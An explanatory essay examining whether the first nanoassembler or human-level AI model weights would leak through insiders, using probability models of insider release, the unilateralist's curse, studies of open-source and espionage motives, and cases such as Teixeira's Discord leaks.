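# Leaks and open release of dangerous technology by individuals: how a first nanoassembler or human-level AI might spread

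## What is the argument that the first nanoassembler or human-level AI would leak?

A nanoassembler is a proposed machine that would build products, possibly including copies of itself, by placing molecules with atomic precision. Human-level AI could do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Either would give its owner a great deal of power. Since the 1990s, scattered writers, many of them enthusiasts for the technology in question, have suggested that the first owner would not be the only one for long, because someone with access to the plans would publish them, or a hacker would steal and publish them, perhaps partly for the prestige. If they are right, much of the planning about who should build these technologies first matters less than it seems to, since the plans would leak whoever held them.

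### The two technologies

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea of the assembler in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Given a design, a supply of simple chemicals and some energy, the machine would build a product by bonding molecules together at chosen positions. It could also build another assembler, so the number of assemblers could double with each generation. Thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion. Both the promise of very cheap goods and the fear of disaster come from this doubling. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler warned that replicating assemblers and thinking machines threatened life on Earth, and he urged society to prepare because he thought the technology would come regardless.

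No nanoassembler exists, and one may be impossible to build, so any claim about a leak depends on an unsettled question. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that nobody could build one because a tool for placing single atoms would itself be made of atoms, so its "fingers" would be too thick for the space and would stick to whatever they held. Drexler replied that Smalley was attacking a straw man, in an exchange of letters published as the *Drexler Smalley Debate* in C&EN, the American Chemical Society's magazine. In 2015 the charity evaluator GiveWell still found no consensus on feasibility. Its *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes a field with a few small, explicitly interested non-profits and little attention from universities, although related techniques such as DNA nanotechnology were being actively studied.

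Unlike nanoassemblers, AI systems already exist, though researchers disagree about how close they come to human level. The part that could leak is the model weights, a very large file of numbers produced by training. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the AI.

The best-known fear about assemblers is "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that turn everything they touch into more of themselves, but other risks may be more serious. In the discussion under Slashdot's *The Dangers of Nanotech* (2001), one commenter cited Robert Freitas's conclusion that such a swarm would either spread slowly or give off enough heat for satellites to detect. Another said that a desktop factory would be much easier to program than a swarm of loose machines. An owner who wanted weapons could have the factory make them. Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarises the risks that worried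 Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which include grey goo, an unstable arms race, terrorism, microscopic surveillance devices and a black market in nanofactories.

The worry with AI is more about skill than machinery. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that terrorist groups and small pariah states could use capable systems to engineer biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, which once took the resources of a great power. Both dangers grow with the number of holders, because a handful of governments can watch and deter one another, but among thousands of holders one reckless or malicious holder is enough to do harm.

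### Leaks, thefts and open releases

A leak occurs when someone with legitimate access to restricted information releases it without permission. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst with clearance to read a secret government history of the Vietnam War, photocopied it and gave it to the *New York Times* in 1971.

Theft means that someone with no right of access, such as a hacker, takes restricted information, or that an insider takes it for a rival. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the secret, including contractors and early customers. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, was an insider, as Ellsberg was. But Fuchs secretly passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which also kept them secret, while Ellsberg released his material to the public.

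In an open release, someone entitled to publish a design, code or model weights makes them available for anyone to copy. For example, Roger Sayle put RasMol, his program for displaying molecules, on the internet for free in 1993.

The argument holds only if the secret reaches the public, or at least a large number of people. Theft by a rival government isn't enough, because it adds only one more holder. A hacker who steals the files and posts them has the same effect as a leaker, but the developer can lock its networks against hackers. It has to choose, watch and persuade its own staff to prevent a leak by an insider like Ellsberg.

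### The argument step by step

The reasoning has five premises:

1. The technology can be written down as information, such as a design file or a set of model weights.
2. Many people will have access to that information.
3. At least one of them will want to release it.
4. A released copy cannot be recalled.
5. The recipients can use what they receive.

If all five hold, the first developer's monopoly is temporary. It lasts for the developer's lead time, the period before anyone else has the technology.

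Model weights can plainly be written down, since they are already a file. It is an assumption that an assembler can be too. A complete design might fit on a disk, but the people building the assembler might still depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written plans do not capture.

How many people have access depends on how the developer works. A laboratory needs researchers, engineers and system administrators, and a company that wants revenue needs customers. Under structured access, customers use the technology through a controlled service, without receiving the plans or other means to copy it. That arrangement would be harder to maintain with an assembler. Emlyn (2000), writing on an email list for technology enthusiasts, noted that a licensed user of one company's general-purpose assembler could get round the patent by having it build a second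 assembler with an entirely different design.

The argument needs only one person to want to release the secret. What philosophers call the unilateralist's curse supports this premise. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the group, so the act happens too often. For example, one colleague can publish the secret even if the other nine rightly think publication is dangerous.

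One person's decision to release a file publicly is permanent because the copies can't be recalled. Police can find and return a stolen kilogram of plutonium, but a file can be copied at almost no cost, without the owner losing anything and without any count of how many copies exist. To undo a public release, somebody would have to find every holder and make them delete every backup, including people who downloaded the file anonymously or live where court orders can't be enforced. The American film industry tried to suppress DeCSS, a short program for unlocking DVDs, and in 2000 a federal court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop publishing it. By then people had copied it to many other sites, some had printed it on T-shirts, and it remains easy to find.

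The developer also cannot repair leaked copies. A firm that finds a dangerous flaw in its own service can change the service or shut it down, but people who have the file can keep running the old version indefinitely. If an assembler could build another assembler, people could copy the machine as well as its design, and recovering every file would not be enough to contain the technology.

A secret that has reached only three known people may still be recoverable, and a copy in a journalist's safe is easier to contain than one on a file-sharing network. Nobody can reverse a wide public release, but surviving copies can become less important as newer versions overtake them.

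The argument assumes that recipients could use what leaks. The atomic bomb is least helpful as a guide to this premise, because nobody can build a bomb from plans without uranium or plutonium. Robert Bradbury (2000) thought assemblers would avoid this obstacle because they would be small and would not generally need exotic materials. A contributor who signed himself dan (1999) estimated the cost of the equipment a group would need if somebody posted the full procedure on the internet. He thought the whole set-up might cost less than $2,000 if cheap micromachined chips and carbon nanotubes at $100 a kilogram sufficed. It would cost about $1 million if the group needed a vacuum system with electron microscopes, and $1 billion if it needed the most advanced semiconductor manufacturing. The range is so wide mostly because so little was known, and he added that nobody could build an assembler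 with the technology of the time at any price. For AI, the scarce input is specialised computer chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to uranium in the nuclear era.

The argument works only if all five premises are true, so each needs its own test against what has happened to weapon designs and AI models in practice. If each had an independent four-in-five chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about one in three. Even if a premise is false, the monopoly could still end, because a rival could invent the technology itself without a leak.

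### Where the argument was made

Different writers in the early debates supplied the five premises, often in passing, and none set out all five. Several were hoping for the outcome more than forecasting it.

Drexler described the danger vividly, but in his exchange with Smalley in C&EN he concluded that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. The idea that the technology would spread through individuals is easier to find on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Many of them admired the free software movement. In January 1998 one member, Mitchell Porter, predicted a web page that would turn a description of an object's shape and substance into an atomic blueprint. Charlie Stross (1998), later a well-known science fiction novelist, replied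 that Porter had just invented the seeds of a "Free Hardware Foundation". It would release blueprints openly, under a licence that lets anyone copy them, so nobody would have to betray a confidence for them to spread.

The symposium on the "singularity" was held the same year. Vernor Vinge used that name for what follows the creation of superhuman intelligence, when progress becomes much harder for people to understand. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson records that he invited 34 people to comment, that 13 did, and that an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Little of it concerned leaks. The argument made there against a single dominant owner relied on ordinary diffusion, since earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes would already be in the world. In his replies, Vinge feared that weapons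 of mass destruction would become very widely available and that smaller groups might use them. His grimmest scenario, however, was of two states racing to build superhuman AI while spying on each other, in which case stolen technology would go to a rival state and not to the public.

The clearest early prediction of a leak came in December, when Eugene Leitl (1998) told the list that he would not be surprised if governments soon declared nanotechnology design software to be munitions. He guessed, and hoped, that the software would have "leaked out via the Open Source model" before officials understood what was happening. He was probably alluding to strong encryption software, which the US government had controlled as a munition while Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread around the world. Leitl also thought that "a small team or a single competent person" could start the runaway process of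 design. His prediction is narrower than the full argument because it concerns the design tools, not the plans for a working assembler. What he called a leak was also close to open release, since NanoCAD, a design program of the time, was already free software.

Paul Hughes (1999) took the hope further the following July, asking whether research could be so open that, once an assembler became possible, everyone with internet access and an advanced desktop microscope that could move atoms could build one. A year later, Hughes (2000) worried instead that one company could dominate the economy by charging other firms $10 billion for a licence and 20% of their future profits. His example was Zyvex, a start-up that, according to MIT Technology Review, intended to build Drexler's assembler. Bradbury replied that this dominance would not last, because every maker of disk drives, semiconductors and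 atomic force microscopes would already have large parts of the necessary technology, and many teams would soon be developing their own assemblers. He still wanted only a limited number of organisations to hold general-purpose assemblers, with independent safety bodies monitoring them and as many people as possible checking the designs.

Later in 2000, the sociologist Bryan Bruns applied the open-source model to nanotechnology at length in *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development*. Of these writers, he comes closest to tying release to prestige. His abstract refers to "individual incentives in a gift culture", an idea from the programmer Eric Raymond, who held that open-source programmers gain standing among their peers by what they give away. Raymond's programmers were giving away their own work, and it is a further assumption that the same reward would move someone to give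 away an employer's secret. Bruns expected openness to improve safety on balance, according to his abstract in the Foresight Institute's *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology*. He accepted that the proposal might raise fears that people who would abuse the technology could get it more easily, in a passage that a 2006 blog post, also titled *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology*, reproduced.

Slashdot readers disagreed about his draft. One commenter under Slashdot's *Open Source Nanotechnology* (2000) argued that the only way to stop anyone seizing power with nanotechnology was to make sure everyone had it. Another argued that the Soviet Union stole the atomic bomb plans but never used the bomb against the United States because it was a large country that had to fear retaliation. Open release, this commenter wrote, would remove the "entry barrier" that keeps less cautious groups out. The introduction to Slashdot's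 November 2001 story on nanotechnology's dangers said the technology would eventually reach the wrong hands because almost everything does. The story offered no case of a leak to support this sweeping generalisation.

The Foresight Institute relayed a report that Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had proposed a more drastic answer. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he reportedly urged scientists to renounce research that could lead to a clear danger of extinction. Not creating a technology is one of the few options left if nothing can contain it once it exists.

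The recent AI form of the argument comes from people who want to prevent the leak. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping the weights of the most advanced systems away from terrorists and pariah states, much as governments restrict other sensitive information about weapons. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call patching known weaknesses in a developer's computers a "tame" problem, because it has a clear test of success. They include insider threats, the productivity lost to security measures, and the need to "prevent ideological leaks" among the "wicked" problems, which have no such test and keep changing as people try to solve them.

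An ideological leak is presumably one by an employee who believes, on principle, that the weights ought to be public. Patching the servers would not stop such a person, who already has access. But the three do not treat the leak as inevitable, and they do not rely on secrecy alone. They also want governments to know where high-end AI chips are and to stop smugglers from supplying them to rogue actors, which would hinder the recipients of leaked weights.

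## How likely is it that one person among many would release it?

The argument depends on many people having access to the secret and at least one of them wanting to release it. A large enough staff can make a leak likely even when almost everyone on it is trustworthy. How likely depends on the chance that any one insider will release the secret, which nobody has measured well.

### The chance of at least one release

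Suppose that n people have access, and that each has the same probability p of releasing the secret over some period, whatever the others do. One person keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. For the secret to survive, the first person must keep it, and the second, and so on, so the probabilities multiply to (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one release is what remains:

P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

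If each of 100 insiders independently has a 1% chance of releasing the technology, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of a release is about 63%. With 1,000 insiders who are each a tenth as likely to release it (0.1%), the chance of a release is again about 63%. The results match because, when each person's chance is small, the overall chance depends almost entirely on the number of insiders times each one's chance. This is the expected number of releasers, which is one in both cases.

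A developer that multiplies its staff by ten must therefore make each person about one-tenth as likely to release the technology if the total risk is to stay the same. To keep that risk below 5% with 1,000 insiders, each insider's probability of release, p, would have to be below about 1 in 19,500. No employer could confirm from experience that its staff were that reliable, because it would have to watch tens of thousands of people to see a single failure.

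### One large site or many small ones

In a December 2008 blog post, "Whither Manufacturing?", the economist Robin Hanson asked whether nanotechnology would concentrate production in a few big plants or spread it among many small ones. In a discussion of secret weapons in the comments, he pointed out that if only three shipyards could build the most advanced ships, an inspector would need to watch only those three, which would be much easier than watching thousands.

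Miller, an economist at Smith College, agreed that this was true of a government inspector but thought it might be false if the secret was more likely to come out through the press or a whistleblower. Hanson didn't see why, since a larger yard should contain more potential whistleblowers. Miller gave the example of a secret ship that needed a third of the industry's capacity. With three big yards, only the top managers of one yard would have to stay silent, while with 3,000 small yards, the managers of 1,000 would. He added that yards differ in how well they keep secrets, so a project using more yards is more likely to include a careless one. He conceded that Hanson would be right if the ship needed only one yard, whatever the yard's size.

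The two economists were counting different people. If each yard has five managers who know what is being built, and each has a 0.1% chance of talking, the chance of a leak is 0.5% with one yard and over 99% with 1,000. But if the shipwrights can also see what they are building, and the job takes the same number of them either way, dividing them among more yards changes nothing in the formula. For a nanoassembler or an AI system, what matters is how many people can copy the design or the weights. A single building might hold a dozen such people or several thousand.

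### What past secrets suggest

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He wanted to show that a very large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would not stay secret for long.

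| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per person per year | Chance of exposure for 1,000 insiders over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 | 4% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 | 4% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 89% |

The last column applies Grimes's method to a group that he did not consider himself. The method treats exposure as a random event that could come at any time. For N people, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the at-least-one formula for a single year. The chance L that the secret has come out after t years is then:

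L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that. For his main results he used the lowest of the three rates, about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a secret known to 1,000 insiders has a 0.4% chance of exposure in the first year and about a 4% chance over ten years.

That is far below the 63% in the earlier example with 1,000 people. The formulas hardly differ, so the gap comes from p, each person's chance of releasing the secret. The earlier example set p at 0.1% over the whole period, while Grimes's lowest rate adds up to about 0.004% over ten years, about 24 times lower.

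Grimes chose his figures to favour the conspirators. He counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about PRISM, although he accepted that far fewer probably did. If only 1,000 had known, the same method would give a rate 30 times as high, and 1,000 insiders would have about a 69% chance of exposure over ten years. The 4% is therefore more like a lower bound than a best guess, at least for secrets like these.

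The sample is also biased in the other direction, because all three secrets came out. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) makes this objection to the general belief that someone always talks. Nobody can count the secrets that have stayed hidden, so nobody knows what share of secrets come out. Grimes acknowledged that his choice of cases might push the rate up, but thought his generous head counts more than made up for it. With only three cases, it is hard to say who is right.

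The paper also contained a mathematical mistake. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes had multiplied the current rate by the whole time elapsed, as if the group had always been that small. Some of his curves therefore rose and then fell, which would imply that an exposed secret could become secret again. Three days after publication a reader, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In the same thread Martin Robbins objected that one of the three estimates was more than 50 times the other two, so they could not support a general value of p. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the changing rate over time. The results for groups of constant size, including the 4%, did not change. The correction did not address Robbins's objection, which is more serious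 here because the answer ranges from 4% to 89% depending on which of the three rates is used.

The model's largest omission is exposure by outsiders. Grimes counted only exposure from within, whether deliberate or accidental. He did the same in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), where he noted that third parties could only make exposure more likely. The simplification was reasonable for his purpose, because including outsiders would have strengthened his case against the conspiracy theories. It is a serious gap when the secret is a valuable file on a computer. If, for illustration, hackers had a 5% chance each year of stealing the file and posting it publicly, the chance over ten years would be about 40%, even with a perfectly loyal staff.

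Someone releasing an assembler design also has to get all of it out, whereas a whistleblower exposing a surveillance programme needs only enough documents to be believed. On the other hand, Hagen points out that confessions and leaks often fail to persuade the public that a conspiracy took place. A complete set of model weights would not have this problem, because anyone with the right computers could check it by running it.

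### Well-meaning people and the unilateralist's curse

Grimes's p is the same for every secret, however harmful its release would be. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why insiders may not be much more careful with a truly dangerous secret, even when they all want what is best for the world.

Suppose that releasing the secret has a true value of −1, counting the benefits and harms to everyone, so release would do more harm than good. No insider knows the true value, so each makes an estimate equal to the true value plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of zero, so nobody is biased towards release. Each person releases the secret if and only if their own estimate is above zero.

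For that to happen, a person's error has to be greater than +1, which occurs about 16% of the time. A single insider would therefore decide correctly about 84% of the time. But with five insiders, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%, and with ten it is about 82%.

When any one of many people can release a technology alone, whether it gets released depends on the person with the highest estimate of the release's value. As the group grows, that estimate tends to move further above the true value, even though the average of many independent estimates tends to get closer to it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it, and so tends to pay too much.

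Each insider is less likely to release a more dangerous technology, but a release can still be likely if there are many insiders. If the true value is −3, each insider has about a 1 in 740 chance of misjudging it badly enough to act. Among 1,000 such insiders, the chance that at least one acts is about 74%.

Bostrom and colleagues offer the hydrogen bomb as a possible real case. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that the benefit of undermining nuclear secrecy outweighed the risk that they might help countries seeking the bomb. Whether they were wrong is still debatable. Thomas Austin, a landowner, more clearly made a mistake when he imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. He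 wanted to hunt them and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this.

The most obvious step is for insiders to talk first, since they may come to agree once they pool their evidence. But they do not always know who the others are, and sometimes telling the others the facts is itself the release in dispute. They may also still disagree after talking.

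Insiders who cannot talk to each other can still correct their own judgement. Someone inclined to release the secret can consider that, if nobody else would, they have probably overestimated the benefits. In the case Bostrom and colleagues work out, true values and the errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each of two people should then act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. If the true value of a release is −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four people acts from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the same change lowers that chance only slightly, from nearly 100% to 94%.

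Few people can make such calculations in real life, so the third way is for them to defer only in what they do, even if they still believe the group is wrong. They could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. In the five-person example, a majority would wrongly favour release only about 3% of the time, compared with 58% when anyone can act alone. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would lower the 58% to 16%.

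This works only if nearly everybody complies. If 990 of 1,000 insiders adopt the principle and ten continue to trust their own judgement, those ten alone have an 82% chance of producing a release with a true value of −1. The principle is useful advice to a conscientious scientist, but a developer can't rely on it to prevent a release.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a moral objection to their own argument. Most of the people who could have leaked the Vietnam War papers that Ellsberg released presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed it, he would have kept quiet. One reply is that the vote could include the public, who were affected by the war and might have wanted the papers released. Another is that people may remember lone actors who did damage less well than those who turned out to be right.

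*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back too much. It gives examples of people who did great good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, similarly suggests that people's instinct to conform may already offset the curse, in which case a deliberate effort to conform would overcorrect. But the LessWrong post accepts that particular caution is warranted in areas such as weapons technology. It holds that the dangers there are widely understood, so altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The case of *The Progressive* counts against that view, since its staff understood the danger and published anyway.

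Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse often doesn't matter in practice, because institutions catch the mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, since many later stages of testing exist to find such problems. He expects the curse to do the most harm where disasters are rare, regulation is weak and the technology is new, and he names future AI as a case of all three. A public leak has no later stage of review to catch the mistake.

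### Are the insiders independent?

The calculations so far treat each insider's decision as independent, but colleagues read the same memos, hear the same arguments and work under the same threats. Insiders who tend to make the same mistakes are less likely to produce a release, because ten of them provide fewer than ten separate chances for someone to go wrong. In the ten-person example, if half the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, such as a misleading internal report, the chance of a release falls from 82% to about 54%.

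A shared workplace culture has the same effect, which supports Miller's remark about careless shipyards. Suppose that nobody leaks in half of all laboratories, and that each person in the other half has a 0.2% chance of leaking. If 1,000 insiders work in one laboratory, and nobody knows which kind it is, the chance of a leak is about 43%. If the same 1,000 people are spread evenly across many laboratories of both kinds, it is about 63%. The average p is 0.1% in both cases. Concentrating the insiders in one laboratory makes the secret more likely to survive, but if each person there has the 0.2% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 86%.

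Shared culture also weakens the case for voting. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. A majority vote there would mostly count the guru's judgement repeatedly. A laboratory whose staff all admire the same founder could have the same problem, whether the founder favours secrecy or openness.

Individual differences can make the simple formula too optimistic. In a staff of 1,000 where 999 would never leak and one certainly would, the average p is 0.1%, yet a leak is certain. Vetting is meant to prevent this case. If it cut everyone's p from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of a leak among 1,000 people would fall from 63% to about 10%. But checks before hiring look for existing warning signs, and someone may come to believe in release only after years on the job. Ellsberg had a clearance, and Edward Snowden, who exposed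 PRISM, was a contractor with access. A check that misses one kind of person will also tend to miss every other applicant of that kind.

Need-to-know rules, which give people only the information their own work requires, probably do more, because they reduce n. If only 50 of the 1,000 staff can copy the complete file, and each has a 0.1% chance of releasing it, the risk falls to about 5%. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison officer between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners divided up secret operations so that no single leak would reveal too much. Grimes's 2021 paper rejects this defence for scientific conspiracies because independent researchers would check the claims and find the fraud. This objection hardly applies to a company guarding a working machine, which does not need outsiders to confirm its results.

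An assembler project might be able to divide its design among teams, so that releasing all of it would take a leaker in every team. Model weights are harder to divide this way, because the developer has to bring them all together on its computers to run the AI. Whoever administers those computers may be able to copy all the weights.

Fear of punishment lowers p for everyone, but none of these works measures by how much. The LessWrong post lists penalties that range from execution and prison to lawsuits and lost promotions, and treats them as a strong deterrent to acting alone. They probably work best on people who expect to be caught and have a career to lose, and less well on those who expect to stay anonymous or have already decided that the release is worth a prison sentence. Punishment also makes insiders' decisions depend on one another, since they can all see what happens to the first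 person who leaks. A long prison sentence may deter the others, while a leaker who escapes or becomes a hero may encourage them.

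## Why would anyone release it, and how strong is the pull of prestige?

A large staff makes a release more likely, but someone still has to want one. One possible motive is prestige, which Bruns's talk of a "gift culture" hinted at. Whoever released the first nanoassembler or human-level AI might expect to be admired for it. Prestige can motivate a release only if the person expects an audience they care about to approve and to know who did it.

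### Whose approval?

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of prestige among scientists in 1957. Scientists cannot own a discovery as an inventor owns a patent. Their reward is recognition for being first, and they normally have to publish to get it. A university group that built a working assembler would therefore have a strong reason to tell everyone how. So might a researcher at a secretive company whose rules withhold credit the researcher has earned. But a technician who published the same plans would gain little recognition, because the credit would go to the people who made the discovery.

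Raymond described a gift culture that works in a similar way among open-source programmers, who publish their code for others to use and change. He noted a strong taboo among them against removing a contributor's name from a project. In 2002, the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole offered an explanation based more on self-interest. *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (Lakhani and Wolf, 2005) summarises their argument that programmers contribute partly because anyone can inspect their code, so good work advertises their talent to future employers.

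Neither theory transfers easily to a leak. An insider who copies a file of model weights shows only that they had access to it, and few employers want to hire someone who gave away their last employer's secrets. An outsider who breaks into a well-guarded laboratory has at least done something difficult. Hackers admired Jon Lech Johansen, the Norwegian teenager associated with DeCSS, because he and two others had defeated the film industry's protection. The two others stayed anonymous, although Johansen said one of them had done the hard part of the decryption. Johansen got most of the fame. He was also criminally prosecuted, and was acquitted.

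The audience can also be much smaller than a profession. In a private chat group, a person can gain standing by knowing or having something the other members don't, even if nobody outside the group approves or finds out.

### What programmers say about reputation

Lakhani and Wolf surveyed 684 developers from 287 open-source projects in 2001 and 2002, and asked each to choose up to three reasons for contributing to a particular project. Only 11.0% chose improving their reputation among open-source programmers, and 17.5% chose improving their professional status. The most popular reason was that the code was intellectually stimulating to write (44.9%), and 33.1% chose the belief that source code should be open.

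Reputation seems somewhat more important in explaining how hard people work. Developers who cared about their reputation in the community put more hours into the project, but feeling creative had about three times the effect. Lakhani and Wolf's full list of factors explained only 18% of the variation in hours.

Reputation may have become a stronger motive since then. Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, put similar questions to 242 contributors in 2020. Among the ten reasons that both surveys covered, reputation rose from last place in Lakhani and Wolf's results to fifth. It rose about as much compared with another survey from the early 2000s, but fell from third to fifth compared with one more, so the trend is uncertain. When contributors described their motives in their own words, 4.1% gave reputation as a reason for starting and 10.6% as a reason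 for continuing. The share citing ideology fell from 12.9% for starting to 8.8% for continuing.

On those figures, prestige does more to keep people contributing than to make them start. That makes it a weaker explanation for a leak, because someone who releases a complete design or a full set of weights only has to do it once and so needs only a motive to start.

People may also be reluctant to admit that they want admiration. Belenzon and Schankerman (2008), in *Motivation and Sorting in Open Source Software Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying records of who had contributed code to which projects. They found that different types of developer tended to choose projects with different licences, sizes and levels of corporate sponsorship. They took this as evidence that developers' motives differ, which fits the surveys. It suggests that a large laboratory would employ some people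 who care a great deal about reputation, whatever the average, although none of the developers in these studies was risking prison.

### What spies' case files show

People who betray government secrets do take that risk. The best-known summary of their motives is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the acronym to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

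In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2017) analysed files on 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, including leaks. The files came from PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. Herbig grouped the offenders by when they began offending, and coders used published sources to judge each person's main motive and any lesser ones. Among these motives, "divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, and "ingratiation" means trying to please someone, such as a lover or a spy's handler.

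| Motive | Main motive, began 1947–79 (68 people) | Main motive, began 1980–89 (74 people) | Main motive, began 1990–2015 (67 people) | Main or lesser motive, began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
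| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Recognition was the main motive for only 2 of the 209 people, but it was much more common as a contributing motive, and increasingly so over time. It played some part for 2 of the 68 people in the earliest group (3%), 7 of the 74 in the middle group (9%) and 18 of the 67 in the latest (27%). Part of that rise may be because the coders recorded more motives per person in the latest group (about two) than in the earliest (about one and a half). But recognition also grew from 2% to 13% of all the motives recorded, which fuller coding alone would not explain.

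These numbers are a limited guide to the pull of fame. Herbig's "recognition" is broader than fame and includes hoping for a promotion and the private satisfaction of being treated as an expert. More importantly, most of the people in the files were ordinary spies who passed secrets quietly to a foreign government. Even in the latest group, 78% committed what Herbig calls classic espionage. Such spies cannot become publicly famous without being caught, so one would expect few fame-seekers among them, as among the atomic spies. The files are therefore better evidence about theft for a rival than about public leaks.

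In *Why Spy Now?*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Wilder (2017) gives prestige a larger role in leaks. She observes that most leakers receive no money, and argues that the internet can reward them differently, by giving a bored or resentful employee an exciting second identity online and admirers who urge them on. She says spying and leaking require a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity, and that the internet can make all three worse.

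This description plausibly fits some leakers, but we can't tell from it how common they are. Wilder focused on self-serving spies and deliberately left "heroic" ones aside, so people who leaked from conscience fall outside her main subject. She also accepted that many people who will never do anything wrong have some of the same traits, so an employer that dismissed everyone who was a little vain would lose many loyal staff.

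### Teixeira and the tank manuals

Jack Teixeira is the clearest recent case of someone leaking to impress an audience. He was a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained communications systems for an intelligence unit. For more than a year he posted secret material to small groups on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The FBI said he did this nearly every day, according to The Week's *Pentagon Discord leaker gets 15 years in prison*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* puts the total at hundreds of pages, many of them top secret.

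Teixeira told the FBI that he wanted to boost his ego, impress his anonymous friends and correct the record about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to *Air National Guardsman Teixeira Gets 15 Years for ‘Exceptionally Grave’ Leak* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024). His lawyers described him as an isolated, autistic young man who spent most of his time online and wanted to educate his friends so that misinformation would not mislead them (WBUR, 2024).

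Each side had a reason to stress its own version before sentencing, but the two accounts are similar. Both centre on Teixeira's friends, and someone who gives a group secrets that nobody else has will usually gain some standing in it. Neither side claimed that he was seeking public fame. According to CBS News, prosecutors alleged that when investigators closed in on his unit, he told other members of the group to delete his messages and to say nothing if anyone came looking.

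He lost control of the material anyway. In early 2023 another member copied documents to a larger Discord group. A user then posted some of them in a group for players of the game *Minecraft*, after an argument that touched on the war in Ukraine. By April they were circulating on Telegram and Twitter. So a leaker who wants to impress a couple of dozen people can unintentionally cause a public release if one of those people wants to impress somebody else.

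Players of *War Thunder*, an online game that simulates real tanks and aircraft, have leaked military documents for an even smaller reward. In July 2021, a player who said he commanded a Challenger 2, a British tank, posted pages from its manual on the game's forum to show that the developers had modelled the tank wrongly. Moderators removed them after the British government confirmed that the manual was still classified. That October, another player posted part of the manual for the French Leclerc tank during an argument about how fast its turret turns. Later leaks involved a Chinese tank shell and American fighter jets, though some of these documents were restricted rather than secret.

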